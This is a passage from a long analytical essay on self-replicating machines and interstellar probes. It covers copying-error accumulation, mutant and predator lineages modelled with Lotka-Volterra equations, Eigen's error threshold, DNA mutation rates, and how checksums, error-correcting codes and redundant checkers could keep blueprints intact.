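A lineage that copied itself more accurately could win even if the extra checks slowed it down. If its first copy took 600 years instead of 500, but q was 0.99, it would be behind for the first eight steps and ahead from the ninth, which is 45 light years from home and would take about 10,000 years to reach. That is too late to interest Kowald's designers, but selection could favour the more accurate lineage long before the original one stopped copying.

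For this to happen, copies would have to inherit the difference, which they could do if it came from a change in the blueprint. If the blueprint sets a limit on the largest flaw a part may have, lowering that limit would make the probe and all its descendants stricter about flaws. Cells can inherit something comparable. *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* describes cells that evolved to tolerate mistakes in their proteins by replacing the proteins faster.

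If the blueprint never changed, inheritance would be much weaker. A probe with an unusually good measuring instrument would build better copies, and they might inherit some of the advantage. But they would have to copy the instrument too, and it would deteriorate like everything else. A designer who protected the blueprint perfectly would therefore remove the most reliable way for a declining lineage to recover by chance.

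### Checking parts against the blueprint

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replied to Kowald that error-correcting codes would keep the blueprint intact and so prevent a cumulative error catastrophe. Kowald had already assumed an intact blueprint, so this does not answer the argument. Ellery also suggested maintaining manufacturing quality through precise measurement and calibration, which does address the problem.

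An intact blueprint gives a machine something to correct its work against. If it specifies a strut 100 millimetres long, a machine can measure each strut and reject those that are too short, however crooked the tool that cut them. Inspection need not be perfect. In the simple rule above, f = 1.5 led to collapse. If an inspector catches nine out of ten flaws, the rule becomes

e(n+1) = 0.1 × (1 + 1.5 × e(n))

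and the error rate settles at about 0.12 per 10,000. Cells do something similar when they destroy faulty proteins.

But the inspector must not deteriorate, and the parent builds it too. A blueprint can state a length as a number, but a machine needs a measuring rod to turn that number into a physical length. If each machine copies its parent's rod with a typical random error of 0.01 per cent, the typical error after 100 generations is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 per cent. If every rod is instead 0.01 per cent shorter than the one it was copied from, the error after 100 generations is about 1 per cent.

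A machine could avoid inheriting its parent's errors in length by taking its standard of length from nature. From 1960 to 1983, physicists defined the metre by the wavelength of light from krypton atoms, which is the same everywhere. A machine that can produce and measure this light does not need to rely on its parent's measuring rod, so errors in length no longer build up from one generation to the next. Hidden cracks and impurities are harder to check for, and a machine may have to break some of its parts to test the rest.

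Physics does not seem to rule out such accuracy. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) reviews a theory about which transformations physical laws allow. One result of the theory is that an accurate self-reproducer must contain instructions that it can copy and a programmable constructor that carries them out. Kowald's probes have both. It is still disputed whether builders would accept the extra equipment and time that such accuracy requires, and Ellery does not estimate how much of either they would need.

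Inspection during construction cannot prevent later damage. Marinko suspects that the ageing of materials is one of the two main limits on interstellar probes, and asks whether any material could survive a journey of more than 10,000 years. Kowald's probes travel for only 500 years at a time, but they might still arrive with worn tools. As in the models Bedian describes, a probe that was accurate enough when new could then start copying itself in such poor condition that it never recovers.

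### Whether wear would prevent a catastrophe on Earth

Kowald's economic argument is much weaker for machines on Earth. At 500 years per copy, 45 generations take longer than any designer would care about. For a factory that copies itself in a year, 45 generations take 45 years if copying does not slow down. For Freitas's microscopic machines, which copy themselves in 100 seconds, 45 generations take 75 minutes. Owners would see their machines deteriorate and would have good reason to make them copy more accurately.

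Self-replicating machines could also reach a harmful population in few generations. By Freitas's figures, one microscopic machine would have to double 109 times to convert the biosphere, and a 100-ton factory would reach the same mass after about 34 doublings. In a scenario by Carl Sagan and William Newman, which Ellery cites, machines would consume the galaxy in 150 generations. In Kowald's model, a lineage lasts 150 generations if it loses less than about 1.5 per cent of its function per generation.

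If every machine built two copies and then stopped, a loss of 5 per cent would cause the microscopic machines to die out after 45 generations, and all the machines ever built would weigh about a tenth of a gram. The factories could still complete their 34 doublings.

But nothing requires a machine to stop after two copies, and the result changes completely if the older ones continue. The first machine then keeps producing first-generation copies, which are nearly as good as it is, and these keep producing good copies of their own. If T(0) is the first machine's replication time, the expected number of machines in generation g after a time t is

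N(g) = t^g ÷ (g! × T(0) × T(1) × … × T(g−1))

If T(0) is 100 seconds and later replication times lengthen as they do in Kowald's model, the population reaches Freitas's final mass after about nine and a half hours. This calculation adds up the first 45 generations and, as before, ignores heat, distance and shortages. Without any decline, it would take a little over two hours. Kowald's probes cannot gain as much from long-lived parents, because each step outwards depends on a new generation of probes. On Earth, machines still in good condition may be close to everything they need.

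The delay would be longer if the machines themselves wore out quickly. Designers could also make escaped machines decline faster by keeping the measuring standards in the factory. Without calibration, the machines would lose accuracy, much as machines that depend on a vitamin would run out of it. The protection this gives depends on how quickly their copies become useless. A loss of 5 per cent per generation would be far too slow to stop the fastest replicators.

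## The view that errors produce new lineages that compete

In Kowald's account, probes die out because flaws build up in their tools while the blueprint stays intact. Errors in the blueprint itself would also mostly do harm, but a rare one might produce a machine that copies itself faster than its parent, or survives where its parent cannot. Its descendants would form a new lineage and compete with the old one for materials, energy and space.

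### Sagan and Newman's warning

The best-known warning of this kind comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They were answering the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that humans are the only technological species in the galaxy because any other species' self-copying probes would already be here. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), they called his argument solipsistic because it makes humanity a special case. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, calculated that probes with the rockets of the time could explore the whole galaxy in 300 million years. At 5 per cent of the speed of light, they would need about 4 million years. On reaching a star, each probe would make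 the required number of copies, then study its surroundings and report home.

According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation could lead self-replicating probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or to multiply beyond any reasonable limit until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. They concluded that no cautious civilisation would build such probes. Centauri Dreams points out that the outcome depends on the replication rate, and that Sagan and Newman chose a much higher rate than Tipler did.

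Tipler had already addressed the danger in his 1980 paper. According to Wiley, Tipler accepted that mutations could change how probes behave or reproduce, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could build in restrictions so fundamental that no faulty copy would function, which is also the aim of Freitas and Merkle's checksums. Wiley agreed with Tipler, citing how rarely computers corrupt the data they copy.

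Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj expected any such restriction to fail. In a letter in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Physics Today's March 1982 collection of replies to Tipler, they predicted that probes would sooner or later cannibalise one another, because finished machines are a rich and convenient source of materials. They thought only a stored rule for recognising siblings would prevent this, and that the rule would eventually break down. They added that an infallible information system would need infinite energy. But designers don't need an infallible system if errors are rare enough for the number of copies they expect.

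The conclusion that nobody would build the probes is weaker than the warning itself. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are not unified, so a few individuals could eventually break any ban. Ellery thinks the probes would be too useful for every civilisation to give them up. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that without very effective government, one of the many independent groups in a settled galaxy would almost inevitably create something that could destroy the galaxy, such as self-replicating machines.

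The galaxy still has its stars and asteroids, so no outbreak of the kind Sagan and Newman described has gone to completion here. This is little evidence of how likely mutation is, because nobody knows whether anyone has ever built a self-copying probe.

### What selection would favour

Tipler's figures illustrate how strongly selection could act at the edge of an expansion. He assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that a probe takes 100 years to copy itself. At 5 per cent of the speed of light, each journey takes another 100 years, so the probes advance 5 light years every 200 years. A variant that copied itself in 50 years would advance the same distance in 150 years. When the originals had covered 3,000 light years, the variant would have covered 4,000, with first choice of materials at every star in the last 1,000 light years.

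A probe could save those 50 years by doing less for its owners. Building telescopes and transmitters and spending years on study all delay the next copy. A mutation that removed these tasks would make the probes useless to their owners but help the lineage spread.

Selection would also favour machines that fail to respond to stop orders. If a machine depends on broadcast instructions, as in Freitas and Merkle's safe designs, a broken receiver leaves it idle. But a machine that runs on its own blueprint and needs its receiver only for stop orders can keep copying itself after the receiver breaks. A stop order would then favour machines with broken receivers, because it halts all the others and leaves them the materials.

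Defences could favour certain copying errors, much as a termination date favours errors that disable it. A blueprint error that hid an escaped replicator from the defenders' sensors would give no advantage until the defenders attacked, but the machines that carried it would then survive and found the next population. Spiegelman's resistant RNA gained its advantage in the same way. Defenders would therefore do better to attack early, while such variants probably do not exist, or to use several methods that no single error can defeat.

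A machine that must make all its own parts would benefit from cannibalizing others. Marinko lists semiconductors, insulation and precision bearings among the hardest components to make, and a probe could take these from another probe. In Poul Anderson's novel *Starfarers* (1999), radiation from an exploding star alters the programs of self-copying machines, as Poul Anderson Appreciation's *The Connection Between The Double Star And The Robotic Predators* (2015) explains. Some start to build new machines with parts from others that can no longer move, and a further mutation leads towards predation. The story is plausible in one respect, because each step gives the machine an immediate benefit.

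Selection may favour different changes at different times. Tipler compared stars to islands and probes to the species that colonise them. Ecologists distinguish between breeding as fast as possible, which suits empty islands, and using resources economically, which suits crowded ones. Tipler expected designers to program their probes to switch from fast breeding to economical use. In a population that mutated, selection could produce the same switch without any designer, though the economical machines would conserve materials only for their own copies.

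### Forgan's predators

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that predatory mutants might explain why nobody has seen an alien probe. Mutant probes that consumed others could keep the total number low. Forgan tested this idea with a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey.

Forgan placed 500 stars in a model of the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life and connected neighbouring stars in a network. At each star, R is the number of original probes, or parents, and P the number of predators, both in thousands. With time in millions of years, the equations are

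dR/dt = b_R × R × (1 − R/K) − d_R × R × P − O_R + I_R

dP/dt = b_P × P × R − d_P × P − O_P + I_P

The parents copy themselves at a rate b_R, which slows as their number approaches K, the most that the star's materials can support. Predators destroy parents at a rate set by d_R, can reproduce only by consuming parents, at a rate set by b_P, and fail at a rate d_P. The terms O and I stand for probes that leave for neighbouring stars and arrive from them, and fewer probes travel when the journeys are longer.

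In the basic version, b_R is 0.6, d_R is 1.333, b_P and d_P are both 1, and K is 20. The numbers at a star stop changing when

R = d_P ÷ b_P = 1

P = (b_R ÷ d_R) × (1 − R/K) ≈ 0.43

which means about 1,000 parents and 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 parents on their own. In the simulation, the two populations first rise and fall about every nine million years. When parents are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten most of them, then starve, and the parents recover. The swings become smaller until both populations settle.

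Other versions changed the timing more than the outcome. With very little traffic between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When Forgan gave each star a different copying rate or a different K, the totals kept fluctuating. The parent probes survived in large numbers in every version, so he concluded that predators would not keep us from detecting the probes.

However, Forgan varied only the parents' copying rate, the number a star can support and the amount of traffic. None of these appears in the formula for R, which depends on how well predators feed and how long they survive. If predators found parents a thousand times as often, b_P and d_R would both be a thousand times larger. The balance would fall to about one parent and less than half a predator per star, and such small populations would soon die out by chance at many stars. Predation could therefore leave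 many probes or very few, depending on hunting rates that Forgan kept fixed.

### Mutants that can live without their parents

Forgan's predators starve when they run out of parents, as foxes would if they ate only rabbits. But a mutated probe might still be able to mine asteroids. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argued that a mutation is unlikely to be so specific that the new probes can consume nothing except their parents. They left out travel between stars and wrote the equations as

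dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

where x is the number of parents and y the number of mutants. The equations have no fixed units of number or time, because nobody knows the real rates. The terms, with the values from their main example, are:

- αx: the parents' growth from ordinary raw materials, after subtracting those that fail (α = 1);
- βxy: parents that mutants destroy (β = 0.5);
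- Bx: parents that turn into mutants, which leave the first population and join the second (B = 0.01);
- δxy: mutants built from destroyed parents (δ = 0.1), which with these values means one new mutant for every five parents destroyed;
- γy: mutants that fail (γ = 0.2);
- Ay: mutants built from ordinary raw materials (A = 0.95).

The parents decline when the mutants destroy and convert them faster than they can copy themselves, which happens when

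y > (α − B) ÷ β = 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98

These equations don't keep the mutants below this level. Even if the mutants never consume a parent, they grow at a rate of A − γ = 0.75 per unit of time, and they keep growing after the parents are gone. If the mutants didn't consume them, the parents would grow faster, at a rate of 0.99, so the mutants win by destroying the parents and not by copying themselves more quickly.

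In the example that Chen and colleagues plotted, both populations start at 300. This puts the mutants at about 150 times the threshold, and the parents disappear almost at once. The mutants then multiply about as fast as the parents would have without mutation, so predation does not reduce the number of probes in the long run. Chen and colleagues expect this to repeat as new mutants arise and replace the old ones.

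The parents could survive if materials were too scarce to support 1.98 units of mutants, but the equations as written include no such limit.

### The advice against a kill code

Chen and colleagues advise designers against giving each probe a kill code that stops it from gathering materials once it has mutated too far to recognise the original probes as its own kind.

Chen and colleagues recommend adding no kill code and keeping the system for recognising other probes independent of the one for gathering materials, so that any predator that arises can also use ordinary materials and continue to spread. Kill code would connect the two systems, making a single mutation more likely to affect both. That mutation might produce a predator, perhaps one that can live only on its parents. In that case, A in the equations would be zero and, with the other values unchanged, the two populations would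 fluctuate around 1.9 parents and 1.98 mutants instead of growing exponentially.

This advice suits someone who wants the number of probes to keep growing, even if the probes are no longer the ones they designed. Someone trying to prevent a runaway would want the opposite because, by the same equations, mutants that can feed only on their parents would keep both populations small, while mutants that can mine for themselves would replace the parents and keep multiplying.

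The warning about connected systems is still useful, but Chen and colleagues do not estimate how often one mutation would affect both systems. The warning also doesn't apply to every kind of kill code. A checksum tests the blueprint directly, so it doesn't depend on one probe recognising another, and it can stop construction before a faulty copy gathers materials.

### Whether a working predator would appear

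Both models begin with a working predator. A single error is unlikely to give a probe all the abilities it would need to find other probes, catch them, take them apart and use the pieces. But a probe designed to salvage broken probes would already have most of these abilities, and would rely on a rule to tell broken probes from working ones. If an error damaged that rule, the probe might start dismantling working ones. Designers could make predators much less likely by leaving out salvage, though old parts would then be wasted.

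Ellery considers a predator-prey ecology unlikely because the probes would fill the galaxy in only 24 generations. If each probe builds two copies per generation and continues working, one probe becomes 3^24, or about 282 billion. (Ellery's figure of 424 billion counts the older machines more than once.) But the probes also have to travel, and Ellery assumes journeys of 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which cover 10 light years each. After 24 journeys, the leading probes would be only 240 light years from home. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take about 10,000 generations.

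That leaves plenty of time for selection. A variant with a 5 per cent advantage can take over a steady population of a thousand machines in about 200 generations. Ellery's other argument, that error-correcting codes could prevent evolution altogether, does not depend on the number of generations, because codes that work well enough would leave no variants to select.

### Whether predators could catch their parents

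Before either model appeared, Wiley questioned the assumption that the original probes are defenceless. Chen and colleagues allow for parents that also feed on mutants by subtracting the parents' gains from β, but they hold β constant. In a real population, parents would also make copying errors, and selection would favour any that helped them to escape or fight back. The mutants might then improve in turn. Neither model includes such an arms race, so neither can be used to predict which side would win.

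Another assumption in the models is that the two populations mix freely, at least around each star. The term βxy means that each mutant destroys a fixed share of the parents per unit of time, however many parents there are. With a billion parents, one unit of mutants would destroy parents at a rate of half a billion per unit of time. This is why the threshold of 1.98 does not rise with the number of parents.

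Suppose instead that a mutant can take apart only c parents per unit of time, because each one takes a while. If r is the number of mutants per parent, then while materials are plentiful the other values give

dr/dt = 0.01 − (0.24 − 0.2c) × r + c × r²

If c is above about 0.5, r keeps rising until the parents are gone. With c = 0.25, r settles at about 6 mutants for every 100 parents, and both populations continue to multiply. Parents alone double in 0.7 units of time. Mutants that need more than about three doubling times to take one parent apart would therefore not replace the parents during the period of rapid growth, so the takeover that Chen and colleagues found requires fairly quick predators.

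Distance also protects the parents. Wiley pointed out that probes spread outwards as fast as they can, and that one probe can hardly catch another between stars. Predators could reach their prey only when it stopped to copy itself, but the predators would also have to stop to copy themselves. Predators that arose on one side of the expansion could not reach the opposite edge before the parents there reached the edge of the galaxy.

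A predator with a shorter replication time could catch up, but slowly. With Tipler's distances and speeds, suppose that predators copy themselves in 50 years and parents in 100. If the predators start 1,000 light years behind the edge of the expansion, they need 120,000 years to reach it, and the edge moves another 3,000 light years in that time. Predators that can live only on other probes would then have to stop, because there are no probes ahead of them.

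Wiley concluded that predators might leave "shadows", regions beyond them that the original probes never reach. If enough predators arose independently on all sides of the home star, they could enclose the whole expansion, but Wiley thought this unlikely because it would take many separate mutations of a very particular kind. Nobody could therefore rely on predatory mutants to contain a runaway lineage, even if they eventually appeared.

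### Replacement and diversification

When Chen and colleagues' mutants take over, they replace the earlier kind of probe, so the galaxy still has only one kind. One dominant type also succeeded another among Barricelli's numbers. Several lineages can last side by side only if something prevents any one of them from displacing the rest.

Replacement and diversification could both make a runaway more dangerous. Replacement can remove a restriction from the whole population, for example when only the machines that ignore an order to stop keep copying themselves. Diversification would make the population harder to fight, since a defence that works against one lineage might fail against another.

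Chen and colleagues' equations show one way that two lineages can last. If A is greater than γ, the mutants can live on raw materials alone, so they destroy the parents and carry on without them. If A is less than γ, the mutants depend on the parents and decline when the parents become scarce, which gives the parents a chance to recover. Forgan's predators depend on their prey in this way, which is why his model ends with two lineages and Chen and colleagues' model ends with one.

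Parasites depend on their hosts in the same way, and self-copying machines could be very vulnerable to them. Von Neumann's constructor builds whatever its blueprint describes, so a parasite would need only a blueprint and a way to get a host to read it. Parasites of this sort have evolved among self-copying computer programs. Tipler saw it as an advantage that people could send his probes new designs by radio. If a mutated probe began to transmit its own blueprint, and other probes accepted it as an update, the mutation could spread at the speed of light. Wiley's argument that mutants cannot catch the leading probes would then not apply. Designers could reduce this risk by having probes accept only updates that carry a code the probes themselves cannot produce.

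Lineages could also compete less by using different resources. Freitas described replicators that feed on living things, float in the air, use methane on the seabed or build themselves from rock. A lineage in the air and another on the seabed would compete very little, but no small change could turn one into the other, because the new machine would need a different energy source and a different way to process its materials. Large machines are less able to specialise in particular materials because each needs many elements. NASA's lunar factory used 18, so a variant that could process only iron could not copy itself.

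Separate habitats require no such changes. A journey of 5 light years takes almost 17,000 years at the speed of the rockets Tipler had in mind. If the machines at a star replace themselves every 100 years, more than 160 generations pass there during one such journey. Populations at different stars could therefore diverge, particularly if one star had plenty of metal and another had little. The divergence would last only until a lineage that did well everywhere reached both stars.

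Physical separation can preserve variety even among direct competitors. Forgan cites a study of competing species arranged along a line, in which each species came to occupy its own stretches. These stretches became longer and fewer over time. With more than five species, however, the boundaries between them could stop moving.

It is uncertain how much variety self-copying machines would produce. *More Recent Developments*, from the same history as *From Idea to Reality*, notes that artificial evolutionary systems tend to produce a burst of new forms and then settle into a roughly stable state. Its authors knew of no artificial system that had kept producing novelty and complexity as life has. It also describes physical systems made of blocks or simple robots. Some of these could in theory pass on mutations, but they copied themselves too slowly, and in surroundings too specialised, to evolve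 significantly.

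## How accurately can a machine copy its blueprint?

Mutant lineages can compete only if blueprint errors get past the designers' safeguards. Tipler, Wiley and Ellery thought engineers could make such errors too rare to matter, while Sagan and Newman feared that one would eventually lead to disaster. Which view is right depends on the length of the blueprint, the accuracy of each copy, the number of copies, and whether the error-checking machinery works.

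### The chance of a perfect copy

Suppose that a machine miscopies each bit of its blueprint with probability e, and that errors strike independently. A blueprint of L bits then comes through unchanged with probability

(1 − e)^L ≈ exp(−e × L)

The product e × L is the average number of errors per copy. When it is 0.01, about 99 per cent of copies are perfect. When it is 1, 37 per cent are perfect, and when it is 10, about one in 22,000 is.

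The blueprint of NASA's lunar factory would have taken about 272 billion bits. Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of 10^-9 per bit as routine in space systems and 10^-15 as desirable for replicators. At 10^-9, each copy of the blueprint would contain 272 errors on average, and a perfect copy would practically never occur. At 10^-15, only one copy in about 3,700 would contain an error.

Ellery and Eiben chose an error rate of 10^-15 for a population of up to a million machines. They note that the right rate depends on the length of the blueprint, but do not give a length. A million copies of NASA's blueprint contain 2.7 × 10^17 bits, so at 10^-15 they would have about 272 errors in total. Designers would need a rate below about 4 × 10^-18 to expect fewer than one error.

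### Eigen's error threshold

A few errors need not ruin a lineage, because selection can remove faulty copies. Eigen worked out how many errors selection can cope with. Suppose that machines with the original blueprint copy themselves s times as fast as the mutants around them. Only a share (1 − e)^L of their copies are originals too, so they keep ahead of the mutants only if

s × (1 − e)^L > 1

which for small e means roughly

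L < ln(s) ÷ e

*Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) gives an example in which the original sequence replicates twice as fast as its variants (s = 2) and the copier gets one unit in 100 wrong. Selection can then preserve a sequence of up to about 69 units. With a longer sequence, copying errors would accumulate faster than selection could remove them, leaving a mix of variants.

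The threshold is a serious problem for theories of the origin of life. Without proofreading, molecules miscopy between one unit in 100 and one in 1,000, which limits them to between about 100 and 1,000 units, according to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence of Exoplanetary Biospheres* (2026). Early life could not have kept a long genome without accurate copying machinery, which itself would have taken a long genome to describe. Engineers avoid this problem because they can build an accurate copier before the first machine replicates.

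Self-replicating machines would need to copy their blueprints very accurately. For a blueprint of 10 billion bits, the error threshold is about 7 × 10^-11 errors per bit if the originals copy twice as fast as the mutants, and about 5 × 10^-12 if they copy only 5 per cent faster. These figures are rough guides. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) notes that the formula applies only when one sequence is best and all the others are equally inferior. A machine's blueprint would not meet this condition, because some errors would be fatal and others harmless.

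Crossing the threshold would not necessarily stop a runaway. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes between losing the best type and losing the whole population. In one of its examples, the best type has three offspring and a mutant type has two, but the best type is twice as sensitive to errors. When errors spoil half of the best type's offspring, they spoil a quarter of the mutant's, and each type leaves 1.5 good copies of itself. If the error rate rises further, the best type disappears, but the mutants keep multiplying. They die out only when errors spoil half of their offspring.

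Machines would be even harder to eliminate through copying errors if parents survived and kept copying, because a bad copy does not damage its parent. Eigen's threshold therefore limits how long a particular design can last, but it does not protect the world from a population of slower, sloppier replicators.

Chance can also eliminate the best type when the error rate is below the threshold. Bull and colleagues note that a finite population in which errors never reverse eventually loses its originals this way, a process known as Muller's ratchet. This could affect a handful of probes at an isolated star.

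### How accurately cells copy DNA

DNA is the best-studied blueprint that copies itself along with its machinery. In bacteria, the copying enzyme usually removes a wrong base soon after inserting it (proofreading). A separate system, mismatch repair, then searches the new strand for remaining errors. Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*, disabled one or both checks in a common soil bacterium and counted the base substitutions that built up over generations. The table gives their rates, with the figure for normal cells taken from a closely related strain. The last two columns apply these rates to the bacterium's 4.2 million base pairs.

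| Working checks | Errors per base pair per generation | Average errors per genome | Perfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.3 × 10^-10 | 0.0014 | 99.9% |
| Proofreading only | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Mismatch repair only | 5.5 × 10^-8 | 0.23 | 79% |
| Neither | 5.7 × 10^-7 | 2.4 | 9% |

Together, the two checks make copying about 1,700 times more accurate.

Error rates in other organisms vary widely. The highest on record for a cell is about 3 × 10^-8 per base, in the engineered bacteria that *Evolution of a minimal cell* describes. *A NHEJ1 mutator allele influencing germline mutation rates sex-specifically in humans* gives a human rate of about 1.1 × 10^-8 per base per generation, which comes to some 70 new mutations per child. Long, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate in the Germline Genome of the Ciliate Tetrahymena thermophila*, measured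 7.6 × 10^-12 per base per cell division in a single-celled pond organism. *Paramecium Genetics, Genomics, and Evolution* calls this the lowest rate ever recorded. But the health of Long and colleagues' cell lines declined more than the substitutions could explain, so other heritable changes must have contributed, and a rate that counts only one kind of error can be misleadingly low.

None of these figures seems to be a physical limit. *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* argues that evolution stops improving accuracy when the remaining benefit is too small for selection to act on. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* disputes this, because yeast makes over 3,000 times as many errors as that explanation predicts. Both papers' explanations leave room for more accurate copying, and Tanneur and colleagues mention artificial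 evolution experiments that lowered the error rate in bacteria to a tenth of its natural level.

Ellery and Eiben call an error rate of 10^-9 routine for spacecraft, which is no better than an ordinary bacterium achieves. With digital copying, however, engineers can add as much checking as they are willing to devote resources to.

### Codes that detect and correct errors

The simplest check is a parity bit. The seven bits 1011001 contain four ones, which is an even number, so the sender adds a 0. If they had contained an odd number, the sender would have added a 1 to make the total number of ones even. If one bit changes on the way, the total becomes odd and the receiver knows something is wrong. The receiver cannot tell which bit changed, however, and if two bits change, the total is even again and the error goes unnoticed.

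Several overlapping parity bits can locate an error. In a scheme that Richard Hamming published in 1950, three parity bits protect four data bits, A, B, C and D:

- the first covers A, B and D;
- the second covers A, C and D;
- the third covers B, C and D.

If B changes, the first and third checks fail and the second passes. No other single error produces this pattern, so the machine can change B back. If only one check fails, the parity bit for that check is wrong. The scheme fails when two bits in the same group of seven are wrong, because they produce the pattern of a different single error and the machine changes a third bit that was right.

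Ellery and Eiben propose to prevent their lunar replicators from evolving by using stronger codes of this type. Each machine would carry perhaps five copies of its blueprint, like the five computers of the Space Shuttle, and would protect them with several layers of coding. In a spacecraft standard they give as an example, one code corrects scattered errors and a second, the Reed–Solomon code, corrects the errors that remain. In the usual version, 32 of every 255 symbols are for checking, and the code can correct up to 16 wrong symbols. Further layers can reduce the error rate as far as the designer likes, and the resources needed grow only in proportion to the number of zeros after the decimal point in the error rate.

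The replicator must also be able to build the decoder. Ellery and Eiben cite a decoder design for one common code that needs 514 artificial neurons, but the control circuit they had demonstrated had two. Ellery's machines may therefore have to use simpler codes at first.

Ellery and Eiben call their proposal "denial of evolutionary capacity", but they write that divergence in a growing population seems inevitable, and that on one interpretation they have "slowed evolution rather than halted it". In a later paper, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery notes that of their main safeguards, only the codes would work for an interstellar probe, because nobody can cut off its supplies.

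### Wiley's argument from computer memory

Wiley was more confident. In ordinary computer memory, each bit is stored as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep renewing it. The computer also has to repair damage from radiation. Computers around the world do this for an enormous number of bits every second, and Wiley considered the number of errors that escape both detection and correction negligible. If engineers can already preserve data this reliably, a civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours should have no trouble preserving a probe's blueprint.

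Wiley also compared probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. A human body goes through some 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, yet many people never develop cancer. Wiley concluded that even if probes were engineered no better than cells, the risk of a "cancer" among all the galaxy's probes should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer.

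This comparison assumes that copying a probe is about as safe as dividing a cell, but there is no evidence for that. It also assumes that the probes stop after one copy per star. If a single machine at each star replaced itself every 100 years, there would be 10^15 replications in a million years, a tenth of the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime.

The argument based on computer memory is stronger, but it covers only part of the copying process. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) confirms that error-correcting codes protect memory effectively, but reports that processors, which do the calculating, still produce wrong results without warning. Meta, Google and Alibaba have all reported such errors. A machine needs a processor, or something like one, to check its blueprint.

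### An example with 7 × 10^32 machines

The following example does not come from the literature, and its error rates are assumptions. Take a blueprint of 10^10 bits and an error rate of 10^-12 per bit, so that e × L is 0.01 and 1 per cent of copies contain an error. Let the population grow to 7 × 10^32, the number of Freitas's smallest replicators that could be made from the whole biosphere. Without a check, about

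0.01 × 7 × 10^32 = 7 × 10^30

copies would be faulty.

This test is deliberately severe. Freitas's smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms and could not store a blueprint of 10 billion bits. Machines that could store it would have to be larger, and there would be fewer of them.

Now suppose that each blueprint comes with a 128-bit checksum, and that an ideal check gives any altered blueprint only one chance in 2^128 of matching it. The expected number of faulty copies that pass is

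7 × 10^30 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 2 × 10^-8

so there is about one chance in 50 million that even one would get through. The length of the checksum is important. With 64 bits, about 4 × 10^11 faulty copies would pass, and with 32 bits, about 2 × 10^21. Yet 128 bits are a tiny addition to a blueprint of 10 billion, so on paper the problem has a very cheap solution.

Each machine must inherit the first machine's checksum unchanged. If each machine calculated a new checksum from its own blueprint, any errors already in that blueprint would pass the check.

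### When the checker fails

The ideal figure assumes that the checker always works. If it wrongly approves a fraction f of the faulty blueprints, the expected number that pass is about 7 × 10^30 × f, no matter how long the checksum is. That number stays below one only if f is less than about 1.4 × 10^-31.

Real processors fall far short of this. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has manufacturing defects that make it silently produce wrong results. When Google tested these defective chips, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks. At these rates, a ten-second check run on a randomly chosen chip would go wrong about twice in a billion runs.

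Most of these failures would be harmless. A miscalculated checksum almost never matches the stored one, so the machine would reject a good blueprint. A failure is dangerous if it makes the check pass regardless of the blueprint, and a longer checksum would not prevent this. If one failure in about 2,000 is of this type, f is roughly 10^-12, and about 7 × 10^18 faulty copies pass instead of 2 × 10^-8.

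Fewer copies would make the checker's job much easier. If 1 per cent of Wiley's 100 billion probes were faulty, the expected number of faulty copies that pass would be only 0.001. A single checker of ordinary quality would probably be enough for one sweep of the galaxy. But if the probes kept replacing themselves for a million years, about ten faulty copies would pass.

Redundancy is the obvious remedy. In work published in 1956, von Neumann showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts by having several copies of each part vote. The voters can fail too, but he applied the same method to them. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) explains that if each level of voting turns a failure rate ε into c × ε², where c is a constant, then after k levels the rate is

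(1 ÷ c) × (c × ε)^(2^k)

With c = 3 and parts that fail one time in 1,000, the rate falls to 3 × 10^-6 after one level, 3 × 10^-11 after two, 2 × 10^-21 after three and 10^-41 after four. The method works only if the parts are reliable enough that c × ε is less than 1, and it assumes that they fail independently.

In the example, three independent checkers that must all approve a blueprint would reduce the expected number of escapes from 7 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^-6. But shared faults would matter far more than the number of checkers. If just one wrong approval in a billion came from a fault that all three shared, about 7 × 10^9 faulty copies would pass.

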